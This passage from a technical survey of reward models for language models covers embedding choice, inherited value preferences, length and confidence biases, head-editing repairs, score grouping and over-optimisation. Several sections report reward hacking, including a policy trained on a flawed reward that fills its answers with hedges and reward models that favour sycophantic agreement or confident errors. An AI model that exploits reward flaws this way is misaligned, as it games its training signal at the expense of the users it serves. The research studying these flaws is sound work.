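A developer can take embeddings from a generative model's hidden states or from a model trained for similarity search. Search models get contrastive training, which pulls together texts that usually share a subject or answer one another. That seems a poor fit for rewards, which have to separate good and bad answers on the same subject. A generative model has to track details that affect the next word, so its hidden states plausibly retain more of them. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) offers some support. It reports sets of directions learned from the representations of two generative models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These directions responded more to small changes of meaning than to similarly worded paraphrases, and they were more selective than the directions of greatest overall variation. The separation was weaker when the change replaced one named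 entity with another.

None of these experiments fits the same reward head to both kinds of embedding, so the advantage of hidden states remains a conjecture. The search models do show that a generative backbone (the language model inside an embedding model) does not guarantee sensitivity. Deng and colleagues found that models built on large language models did modestly better on numbers than older encoders, at 56 per cent against 51 per cent. On Cao's difficult negation test, results varied far more within each type of model than between the two. The table gives accuracy in per cent, before and after reweighting with 200 examples.

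| Embedding model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 109 million | 53.9 | 71.3 |
| bge-large | 335 million | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| multilingual-e5 | 560 million | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 55.0 | 72.0 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 7 billion | 58.5 | 71.5 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 7 billion | 81.8 | 87.4 |

Larger models do better within a family. The larger gte-Qwen2 model scores 27 points higher than the smaller one, but another model of the same size does worse than one with 335 million parameters. Reweighting adds more than 10 points in most rows, which is comparable to the gain from choosing a larger model, and it needs no new network. For roles, Denning and colleagues found no improvement with size.

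*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that embeddings trained to separate near-identical sentences with different meanings generalise less well in search. A developer who needs an embedding only for rewards may accept that loss.

There is also no single best layer or pooling method (way of combining token vectors into one). In the role experiments, the best hidden-state result came from the fifth of GPT-2's twelve layers, but reversals stayed too close to the original sentence in every layer, and averaging over tokens did not fix this. Tang and colleagues got poor results from the last token's vector, but in a generative model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole response. If an answer describes using a hot dryer and ends by saying never to do it, most of the vectors in an average come from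 tokens before the warning.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made little difference to the separator that Razin and colleagues computed for statements of agreement. But that task was easy, and tuned and untuned models could differ more on judgements that require following a complicated request.

### Preferences inherited from the language model

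A reward model can also inherit preferences from its underlying language model that no rater expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work with this method had found that, of two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

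To measure the difference more broadly, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question and psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as success and ability) and communion (such as love and friendship). The ten highest-scoring tokens from Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. All ten reward models ranked highly on RewardBench, so you can't tell from a good benchmark score which of these preferences a model has.

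The same split appeared in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities p and q that two language models give to a one-token answer with the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The logarithms treat one model as if reward training had turned it into the other, much like the implicit reward in DPO. The factor in front of them removes tokens that neither model would write. "Freedom" scored above "Love" going from Gemma to Llama in all 21 pairings of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Using a larger model therefore does not protect against inherited preferences.

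Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a three-billion-parameter Llama, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped about a third of the way through. With another dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

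The rescaling example suggests why this happens. Few raters have to choose between love and freedom, so that ranking depends largely on the starting model rather than the comparisons. These experiments updated the language models during training, and a frozen embedding would presumably give the starting model at least as much influence. One-word answers are an extreme case because they contain nothing else to judge, but earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns.

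### Keeping the text-generation loss

Training the whole network can correct a poor embedding, but it can also damage a good one. A new reward head starts with random weights, and its first gradients can distort features that the language model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original word-prediction head alongside the new reward head and trained both on the same hidden states. The total loss is

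L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss and α sets the balance. Their most reliable choice for the second term was

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x))

Here π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the word-prediction head gives to the chosen response, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as that probability rises, so the hidden states have to stay useful for writing good responses while the reward head learns to score responses.

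Yang and colleagues motivate the extra term with an adversarial objective, in which the reward model should fit the comparisons but leave little reward for a policy that optimises against it, subject to a KL penalty. The best such policy has an exact formula, and substituting it into the objective gives text-generation losses like the one above. In that derivation the reward and the policy determine each other. The practical method weakens this relationship by using separate heads, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its robustness.

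The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models built on a two-billion-parameter Gemma. Only the first of the three tests comes from the same source as the training data.

| Comparisons | Training | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Head on frozen embedding | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Whole reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
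| 400,000 | Head on frozen embedding | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Whole reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen head's performance on the same-source test, which suggests that the embedding limited it, as seemed to happen in Sun and colleagues' helpfulness results. The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 comparisons, it did better on all three tests than we would expect from so little data, given the results of ordinary training or of averaging three ordinary reward models.

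The method also improved best-of-n sampling: with seven-billion-parameter reward models and up to 405 responses per prompt, the gold score rose by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. But the gold model and these proxies all came from Mistral 7B. If reward models inherit preferences from their starting model, the scores of a proxy that stays closer to that model might match the gold model's partly because both started from Mistral. The shared starting point can't explain all of the improvement, since proxies built on Gemma improved too, but the advantage was larger with Mistral.

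Later evidence makes this concern more serious. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with this regularisation on more than 630,000 comparisons. A striking gap between agency and communion remained. They did not isolate the effect of the text loss, but preserving what a language model learned may well preserve its preferences along with its understanding of language. (An information bottleneck works in the opposite direction, by removing information that the labels do not require.)

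### Bringing distances into line with scores

A Lipschitz penalty changes the embedding more directly. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* uses one to search for good designs with only a fixed set of past results. The problem resembles optimising a learned reward: a model learns to predict scores, and a search then looks for a design with a high predicted score. For designs with embeddings zᵢ and known scores yᵢ, the penalty is

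L_lip = Σ max(0, |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − L)

The sum covers all pairs from one task, and L is the median of their ratios of score difference to distance. If two designs are 0.1 apart and their scores differ by 1, their ratio is 10. With L = 2, the pair adds 8 to the penalty, and moving the embeddings to 0.5 apart removes that contribution. The penalty therefore separates designs that really differ in quality, so that a smooth head can represent the difference. It only pushes embeddings apart, so it doesn't bring together distant designs with equal scores. Spreading out the whole space also lowers the penalty without changing any relative distance, so other parts of the training have to limit the scale.

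The experiments combined this penalty with a contrastive loss that groups tasks with similar descriptions. In one version, a small language model learned its embedding with these two losses, and a separate network then predicted scores from the frozen embedding. On eight of nine tasks, which included robot design and superconductors, its best designs were better than those from the unmodified version. Its average rank among six methods improved from 4.8 to 4.1. Another version trained everything together, and its average rank improved from 2.7 to 2.2. Many of the individual differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the contrastive loss.

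The separate-network version performed worse with an embedding model initialised from a pretrained language model than with one trained from scratch. The pretrained model gave much of its attention to punctuation-like tokens and the end-of-text marker, and little to the numbers that described a design. Pretraining is presumably far more useful for text responses.

Applying the penalty to preferences raises another problem, because raters choose between answers instead of giving them numerical scores. A developer could use scores from an existing reward model, but the penalty would then build that model's errors into the embedding. For example, if the old model wrongly gave a long, confident answer and a short, correct one very different scores, the penalty would move them farther apart in the embedding.

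### Similarity to a target as the reward

If embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity between a response embedding e and a target embedding t is t·e, so a similarity reward is a linear reward with t as its weights. Everything t represents therefore counts towards the score, including the target text's subject and phrasing, whereas a reward head fitted to preferences can learn to put little weight on wording.

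Frias audited a check in a working agent system. The check is meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed, which it does when the cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning. One rewrite turned an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, yet had a similarity of 0.96. The similarities were even less informative when a quantity changed or "must" became "should" than when the change was a negation.

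Rewards built on the same measure would have the same fault. If a reward is zero up to a similarity of 0.8 and then rises steadily to 1, the reversed drug instruction would earn 0.80, while the least similar of Frias's faithful rewrites, with a similarity of 0.87, would earn about 0.35. A pass/fail reward is no safer. Frias tested nine configurations of embedding models with the default threshold of 0.8 from a popular answer-grading tool, and they accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of wrong answers.

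Choosing a better embedding model helps, but one threshold still has to cover texts with very different amounts of shared wording. In Frias's tests, the best threshold moved by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. When only the embedding model was changed, to the one that had done best in the controlled comparison, the check performed at chance on new texts.

The choice of embedding also matters when an agent's reward is the similarity between an image and a written goal. Rocamonde and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid this way with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. The humanoid learned five of eight poses from text descriptions alone, including kneeling and doing the splits. Only the largest of the four CLIP models tested gave a usable reward, and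 the simulation needed realistic textures for CLIP to work properly on its images.

They also tried to remove irrelevant directions from the reward. A neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot", gives a baseline embedding b, and the written goal gives g. For a picture with embedding s, the reward is

R = 1 − ½‖α s_L + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where s_L is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. When α is 0 and the vectors have length 1, this equals ordinary cosine similarity. When α is 1, only the picture's position between the neutral description and the goal matters. That removes scenery and lighting from the score, but it also removes any part of success that the two descriptions fail to capture.

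*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang et al., 2024) studied how errors in such rewards affect agents that follow instructions. The agents often learned worse from these rewards than from a reward for exploration alone. Cosine similarity was prone to false positives, which reward behaviour that doesn't follow the instruction. These did more harm than false negatives, probably because a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour, while a false negative only leaves the agent with less to learn from.

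## Errors in the reward before anything is optimised

A learned reward model can misjudge ordinary answers before any policy is trained on it. Training does not force the reward head to ignore wording, so it may favour a confident tone. It may also give very different scores to equally good answers, or give extreme scores because training has pushed some embeddings far apart. Researchers have proposed a fix for each fault, but optimisation tends to magnify the errors that remain.

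### Weight on length and tone

A spurious feature is a property, such as length or tone, that correlates with preferred responses in the data without making them better. If the more accurate answer is also longer in most pairs, training puts weight on length as well as accuracy. Training can separate the two only if the data includes pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

Raters' habits can have a similar effect. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who partly fall back on a default, such as preferring familiar formats or concise answers. If the habit gives each response a fixed bonus b on top of its considered value R, the log-odds of choosing response 1 over response 2 are

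(R₁ + b₁) − (R₂ + b₂)

This is a difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model fits it perfectly and the fitted reward includes the bonus. The reward then ranks the less valuable option higher whenever its extra bonus exceeds its shortfall in value, and a good fit doesn't rule out this error.

The direction of the error also varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school maths problems. It compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, penalised length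 and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers also lowered accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it 24 to 63 per cent of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

### Sound answers against flawed ones

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests many such errors at once, using a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs of sound and flawed answers in 13 categories. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance, and the rest came from an existing general test. For the legal pairs, two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, and law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed legal answers were only 1 per cent longer on average, so length explains little of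 the result.

Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the test pairs. The range was much wider within individual categories, as this selection shows.

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest rate of preferring the sound answer (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cites invented cases | 34 | 98 |
| Omits part of a legal test | 46 | 79 |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87 | 100 |
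| Bends the reasoning towards the user's wishes | 51 | 99 |
| Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 21 | 77 |
| Answers a similar but different question | 45 | 90 |
| States factual errors confidently | 62 | 81 |

Each legal category has only about 60 to 70 test pairs, so a single rate could be off by roughly 10 points. An error of that size is not enough to explain one model's rate of 21 per cent, which shows that it mostly preferred legal answers with the caveats removed. This preference fits the penalty for uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than one with three billion.

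An average score also hides which errors a model makes. The 1.8-billion-parameter model spotted invented cases 94 per cent of the time but failed to notice omitted legal elements more than half the time. A developer would need to know how the model will be used before choosing between models with similar averages.

### Removing directions from the head

HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, changes only the reward head. For each model they chose the three or four legal categories with the worst results on a separate training set, which had about 20 pairs per category. The method then works as follows:

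1. Find the pairs where the model scores the flawed answer higher.
2. For each of these pairs, subtract the sound answer's embedding from the flawed answer's. Average the differences within each category and scale the result to length 1. This gives one hacking direction per category.
3. Find the part of the head's weight vector *w* that lies in the space spanned by these directions. Call it Pw, where P is the projection onto that space.
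4. Subtract a multiple of that part:

w_new = w − αPw

Using only the misordered pairs guarantees that the head gives each direction a positive weight. The averages can be rough, since some come from only three pairs.

If v is one of the hacking directions, the edit changes its effect on the score to

w_new·v = (1 − α) w·v

With α = 1, the average misordered pair becomes a tie. Suppose each embedding has one number for soundness and one for confidence, with weights of 2 and 1. A sound, cautious answer at (0.8, 0.2) scores 1.8, and a flawed, confident one at (0.5, 0.9) scores 1.9. With α = 1, the weights become about 2.05 and 0.88, and both answers score 1.82. With α = 1.5, the sound answer leads by 0.05.

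α was between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight models, so every edit reversed the head's reward along these directions instead of just removing it. At 2.5, the new penalty is one and a half times as strong as the old reward. Reversal is useful when the features usually accompany bad answers, but it could also penalise an answer that is confident because the law is clear.

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted categories, although their results for the individual models average about 24. On the other categories, five models improved and three got worse, with changes between −1.9 and +4.4 points. Two models lost 4.7 points on the tests where polished writing hides an error.

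The edits also seemed to help on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer presentation. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models and barely changed for the other. One model gained 20.7 points, and the rest gained about 3 on average. Performance on RM-Bench also influenced the choice of α, so this test is not fully independent. Accuracy fell in some subjects. One model's accuracy doubled to 64 per cent on hard chat questions but fell from 36 to 29 per cent on hard maths.

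HARVE did better on the targeted categories than fine-tuning on the same legal pairs, but the fine-tuning was light. It used a small learning rate, at most 942 pairs in total, and kept the reward head frozen. A larger training run might close some of the gap, though it would take more compute.

Length and polish alone do not explain the hacking directions. The researchers estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the sound answers, and its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points. Removing only the rest of each hacking direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7 points.

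Liu and colleagues conclude that the features interact. But a linear head adds the contributions of different directions, so it can't contain an interaction between them. A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when a score gap crosses zero. Removing half of the flawed answer's lead may leave every pair in the wrong order, while removing all of it can correct many pairs at once.

### Do edited heads work under optimisation?

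The HARVE experiments did not use an edited head for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. A later paper with the same first author did. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained an encoder to measure seven attributes of an answer from its embedding, including length, confidence and agreement with the user. If z is the measured attribute and h the embedding, the covariance between the reward and the attribute is

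Cov(w·h, z) = w·C, where C = Cov(h, z)

Removing the part of *w* along C therefore makes the reward uncorrelated with the attribute, at least on the data used to estimate C. Average gains on three benchmarks were 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points with C, but at most 0.6 points with the direction the trained network uses to represent the attribute. For a new dataset, the method uses unlabelled answers to choose which attributes to edit. Combining several edits raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

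The edited reward models improved most on 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one had at least as much formatting. Their average score on these pairs rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 per cent, so the gain shows that the preference for length became weaker, but not that the models became better at judging content.

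Training a policy is a better test. The researchers used one reward model, before and after editing, to train two small chatbots with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm generates a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, judged the results.

| Chatbot | Training reward | Quality, 1 to 10 | Needless wordiness | Average words |
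|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

The edited reward prevented most or all of the added wordiness. It raised judged quality for one chatbot and made no difference for the other. These results are encouraging but come from one reward model and one judge.

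Fein and colleagues found a smaller benefit in best-of-64 sampling. They removed a length direction from the embeddings, which has the same effect on a linear score as removing it from the head. Among answers to the same maths question, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

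Their linear edit did not fix agreement with users, because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. *BiasReducer* lowered its judge's ratings for sycophancy, or excessive agreement. The results may differ because flattery is usually worthless, whereas a user's suggested answer is sometimes right. Subtracting a direction can only lower the weight on agreement everywhere, but the reward should depend on whether agreement is justified.

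Other repairs act earlier in the network or during training. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses features linked to presentation in an already trained model, and raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard questions by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Many of the formatting features were in early layers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) trains a representation that separates spurious factors from intended ones, and proves that this is possible under certain assumptions about how the data arise. These approaches can change more than a head edit can, because the head receives only the last layer's output.

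### Different scores for equally good answers

Many questions have several equally good answers, but a reward model may still rank some above others. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The table gives scores from Skywork V1, a leading reward model.

| Answer | Won a title in 2019? | Score |
|---|---|---|
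| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Djokovic and Farah are both correct answers, but their scores differ by 18 points. Farah, who won the men's doubles with Cabal, scores below Sock, who won nothing that year. The model may score famous players higher, or it may not encode who won the doubles. Either way, most of the variation in its scores does not reflect quality.

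Such differences matter in reinforcement learning even when they are tiny. GRPO usually divides each response's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group consists of two equally good answers that score 5.00 and 5.02, this turns the scores into −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10. The policy then learns to prefer whatever feature caused the difference.

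Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures of a reward model, both of which count score gaps below a chosen tolerance ε as ties. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores more than ε above a worse one. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because they are built on the assumption that one answer in every pair is better.

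They also show why a continuous score can't be perfect on both measures in a simple model. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and a response's score is its level plus an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. A better answer then always scores higher. But two answers at the same level can be nearly 1 apart, and two at neighbouring levels can be nearly tied. For neighbouring levels and a tolerance between 0 and 1,

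discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which rises from ½ at ε = 0 to a maximum of 5/6 at ε = ⅔. Raising the tolerance treats less noise as real but more real differences as ties. Rounding each score to the nearest level instead gives a perfect 1 on both measures.

Rounding uses only the original score, so it adds no information. It helps by putting the boundaries between levels in the right places, which a fixed tolerance on gaps cannot do. If the errors are normally distributed, scores from different levels overlap and rounding is no longer perfect. For two levels and errors with a standard deviation of half the distance between them, the formulas give an average of 0.72 for the rounded score and at most 0.68 for the original.

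### Grouping the scores

In practice nobody knows where the levels are, or how many there are for a given prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty. They score each response four times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, here with a probability of 2 per cent, and estimate a standard deviation from the variation between runs. They then group responses so that the rewards of any two in a group have at least a set probability of being within a distance Δ of each other. Each group gets a whole-number reward, in order of average score.

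For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and the required probability is 0.8. If dropout gave a standard deviation of 2 for each answer's score in the Wimbledon example, the scores for Djokovic and Hsieh would have a probability of about 0.86 of being within 10 points of each other, so the two answers could share a group. Djokovic and Cabal could not, because their probability would be only about 0.07. Farah and Hingis could share a group, with a probability above 0.99, even though only Farah is correct. Grouping can remove meaningless differences between scores, but it cannot add a distinction that the reward model missed.

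The table shows results, in percentages, for four reward models tested on questions with several correct answers. Scores were rescaled for each prompt, and gaps of up to 0.10 were treated as ties. The strict test in the last two columns requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, original | Specificity, grouped | Strict test, original | Strict test, grouped |
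|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Skywork V1 almost always scored a correct answer above a wrong one, but treated two correct or two wrong answers as equal less than half the time. Grouping answers improved the average of these two measures for every model. It also greatly lowered performance on the strict test, which a model fails if even one wrong answer is in the same group as a correct one. Averaging the four dropout scores without grouping did not help, so the improvement came from the grouping.

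Viswanathan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether a policy exploits these differences. They trained reward models on two kinds of comparison. Most pairs contrasted an answer that followed the instructions with one that did not. The rest contrasted two equally correct or equally incorrect answers, with the one containing hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" labelled as preferred. They then trained a policy on each reward.

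When hedging pairs made up 20 per cent of the data, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it added more hedges. Its answer to one riddle about a casino eventually repeated "possibly" throughout. With grouped rewards, hedging increased less and the policy kept its ability to follow instructions. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10 per cent hedging pairs but failed badly with 20 per cent.

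The last experiment used the four real reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three tests of maths and instruction-following, for 24 comparisons in total. Grouping did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the other 14 showed no significant change. One standard deviation is a fairly weak threshold, because each condition had only three training runs. In one of the 14, the average maths score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one run went badly wrong, but the runs varied so much that the fall did not count as significant.

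Some of the improvements were also just smaller losses. With the weaker KL penalty, training on GRM's original scores lowered the policy's maths score from 47.2 to 39.5 per cent, while with grouping it fell only to 45.9. The smaller fall is still valuable to a developer who has no automatic checker, but it doesn't mean that the policy learned more maths from the reward.

All the reinforcement learning used one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one algorithm, GRPO. Grouping made training run about 15 per cent slower. It could also make the policy learn more slowly or limit how good it gets, because the reward doesn't favour the better of two responses in the same group. This would matter most late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

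### How training stretches the embeddings

Extreme scores can also come from the embeddings themselves. When developers train the whole network, they can increase the score gap in a pair by changing the head or by moving the two embeddings. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the gap as

r⁺ − r⁻ = ‖w‖ ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ cos ψ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses and ψ is the angle between their difference and the weights. In their experiments the length of *w* started near 1 and stayed there. Training therefore widened the gaps by pushing the embeddings apart or turning their difference towards *w*.

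Suppose cos ψ is 0.2. If two embeddings are 5 apart, the reward gap is 1 and the rater has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the first response. If they are 25 apart, the gap is 5 and the chance is over 99 per cent. The loss is lower at the larger distance, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already ranks correctly, though more and more slowly. During training, the average distance grew, and a minority of pairs ended up much farther apart than the rest. If the embedding is frozen, the distances are fixed and only the weights can grow.

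Hong and colleagues argue that the main problem is the spread in the embeddings' lengths (norms). A score is ‖w‖ ‖h‖ times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector w and the embedding h, so a longer embedding gives a more extreme score at the same angle. They measure the resulting overfitting but call it over-optimisation.

The evidence that length is the main cause is mixed. A loss that pushed scores apart even harder gave less accurate reward models, which is consistent with the argument. But a loss that removed the influence of overall score size also did worse than ordinary training. The embedding lengths plotted for one three-billion-parameter model all lie between roughly 174 and 186. At the same angle, a 7 per cent difference in length would change a score by only 7 per cent, so the growing distances between embeddings and their changing angles probably matter more.

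### The sum-to-zero penalty

To limit the stretching, Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. If m is the average score of all responses in a training batch, both chosen and rejected, the new loss is

L = L_BT + λm²

The m² penalty is zero when the scores in the batch add up to zero, so scores of 100 and −100 cancel out and add nothing to it. Its derivative is the same for every response in the batch, which doesn't quite match the researchers' description of the penalty as acting most strongly on responses with extreme scores.

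What it does penalise is easier to see by averaging over many batches. Let a be the average score of the two responses in a pair. If each batch contains B independently chosen pairs, the expected penalty is

λ[(mean of a)² + (variance of a)/B]

Scores of 5 and −5 therefore incur no penalty, but scores of 12 and 2 do, although the gap is the same. The penalty discourages anything that raises or lowers both scores in a pair. Ordinary comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the part shared by both scores, so limiting it need not reduce the fit. The penalty plausibly also stops some embeddings from becoming long in directions the comparisons never tested.

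The researchers tested the penalty on four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They varied whether the prompts were new and whether the responses came from new models. Reward models trained without the penalty did much worse on responses from new models. For one of them, the agreement between its rankings and the gold rankings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.705 to 0.587. Reward models trained with the penalty agreed best with the gold model in all four combinations, and their embedding lengths changed less on new data.

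On an eight-billion-parameter model, the penalty changed which questions the reward model got right. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in per cent.

| Penalty strength λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The better answer is the more elaborately presented one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs. With the strongest penalty, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard pairs and fell by 6.5 on easy pairs, while the overall result stayed the same. The model therefore seems to rely less on presentation without getting better at judging content. This may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs.

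Results from reinforcement learning were consistent with this. In a test with a gold reward model, the gold score kept rising under the penalised reward but stalled in the second half of training under the ordinary one. In another test, a chatbot trained on the penalised reward wrote answers about 40 per cent shorter than one trained on the ordinary reward. Its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model was only slightly higher, at 9.0 per cent compared with 8.4.

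### Close pairs get too little weight

The head also learns less from a comparison when the two embeddings are close together. A gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair changes that pair's score gap in proportion to the squared distance between its embeddings. If two pairs are equally misjudged but one has embeddings ten times closer together, its gap changes a hundred times less.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that this is also a practical problem when training the whole network. In the RewardBench test, pairs of solutions to reasoning problems had the closest embeddings and produced the smallest updates. A correct program and a copy with one fatal error have nearly the same embedding, while a refusal and a harmful answer have very different ones. With ordinary training, the model therefore learns least from some of the pairs where a small difference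 decides which answer is right.

The proposed fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where μ is a running average of the distances. A pair at a tenth of the average distance gets ten times its usual weight, and a pair at twice the average gets half. In the example of two equally misjudged pairs, the closer pair's gap would now change a tenth as much as the other pair's, instead of a hundredth. NormBT improved reward models built on two language models and trained on two datasets, with gains of over 5 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

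The extra weight is useful only if the labels are reliable. Two answers may be close together in embedding space because one contains a subtle but decisive mistake, or because they are equally good and the rater had to guess. NormBT gives both pairs the same extra weight, so on a noisy dataset it could train the reward model to distinguish between equally good answers.

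## What optimisation does to a slightly wrong reward

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward overrates it. Suppose the proxy reward U of each response is its true quality V plus an error X unrelated to quality. The response with the highest U will then usually have an above-average V and an above-average X. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

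### Selection for error

If V and X are both normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Gao and colleagues use this formula to describe the mildest way a proxy can fail. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so only half of the apparent gain is real. For example, if V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an expected proxy score of about 3.5 but an expected true quality of about 1.8. Choosing by true quality would have given 2.5.

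More selection still helps, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.3 with 1,000 responses. Independent normal errors inflate the reward of the selected response, but they can't make heavier optimisation harmful.

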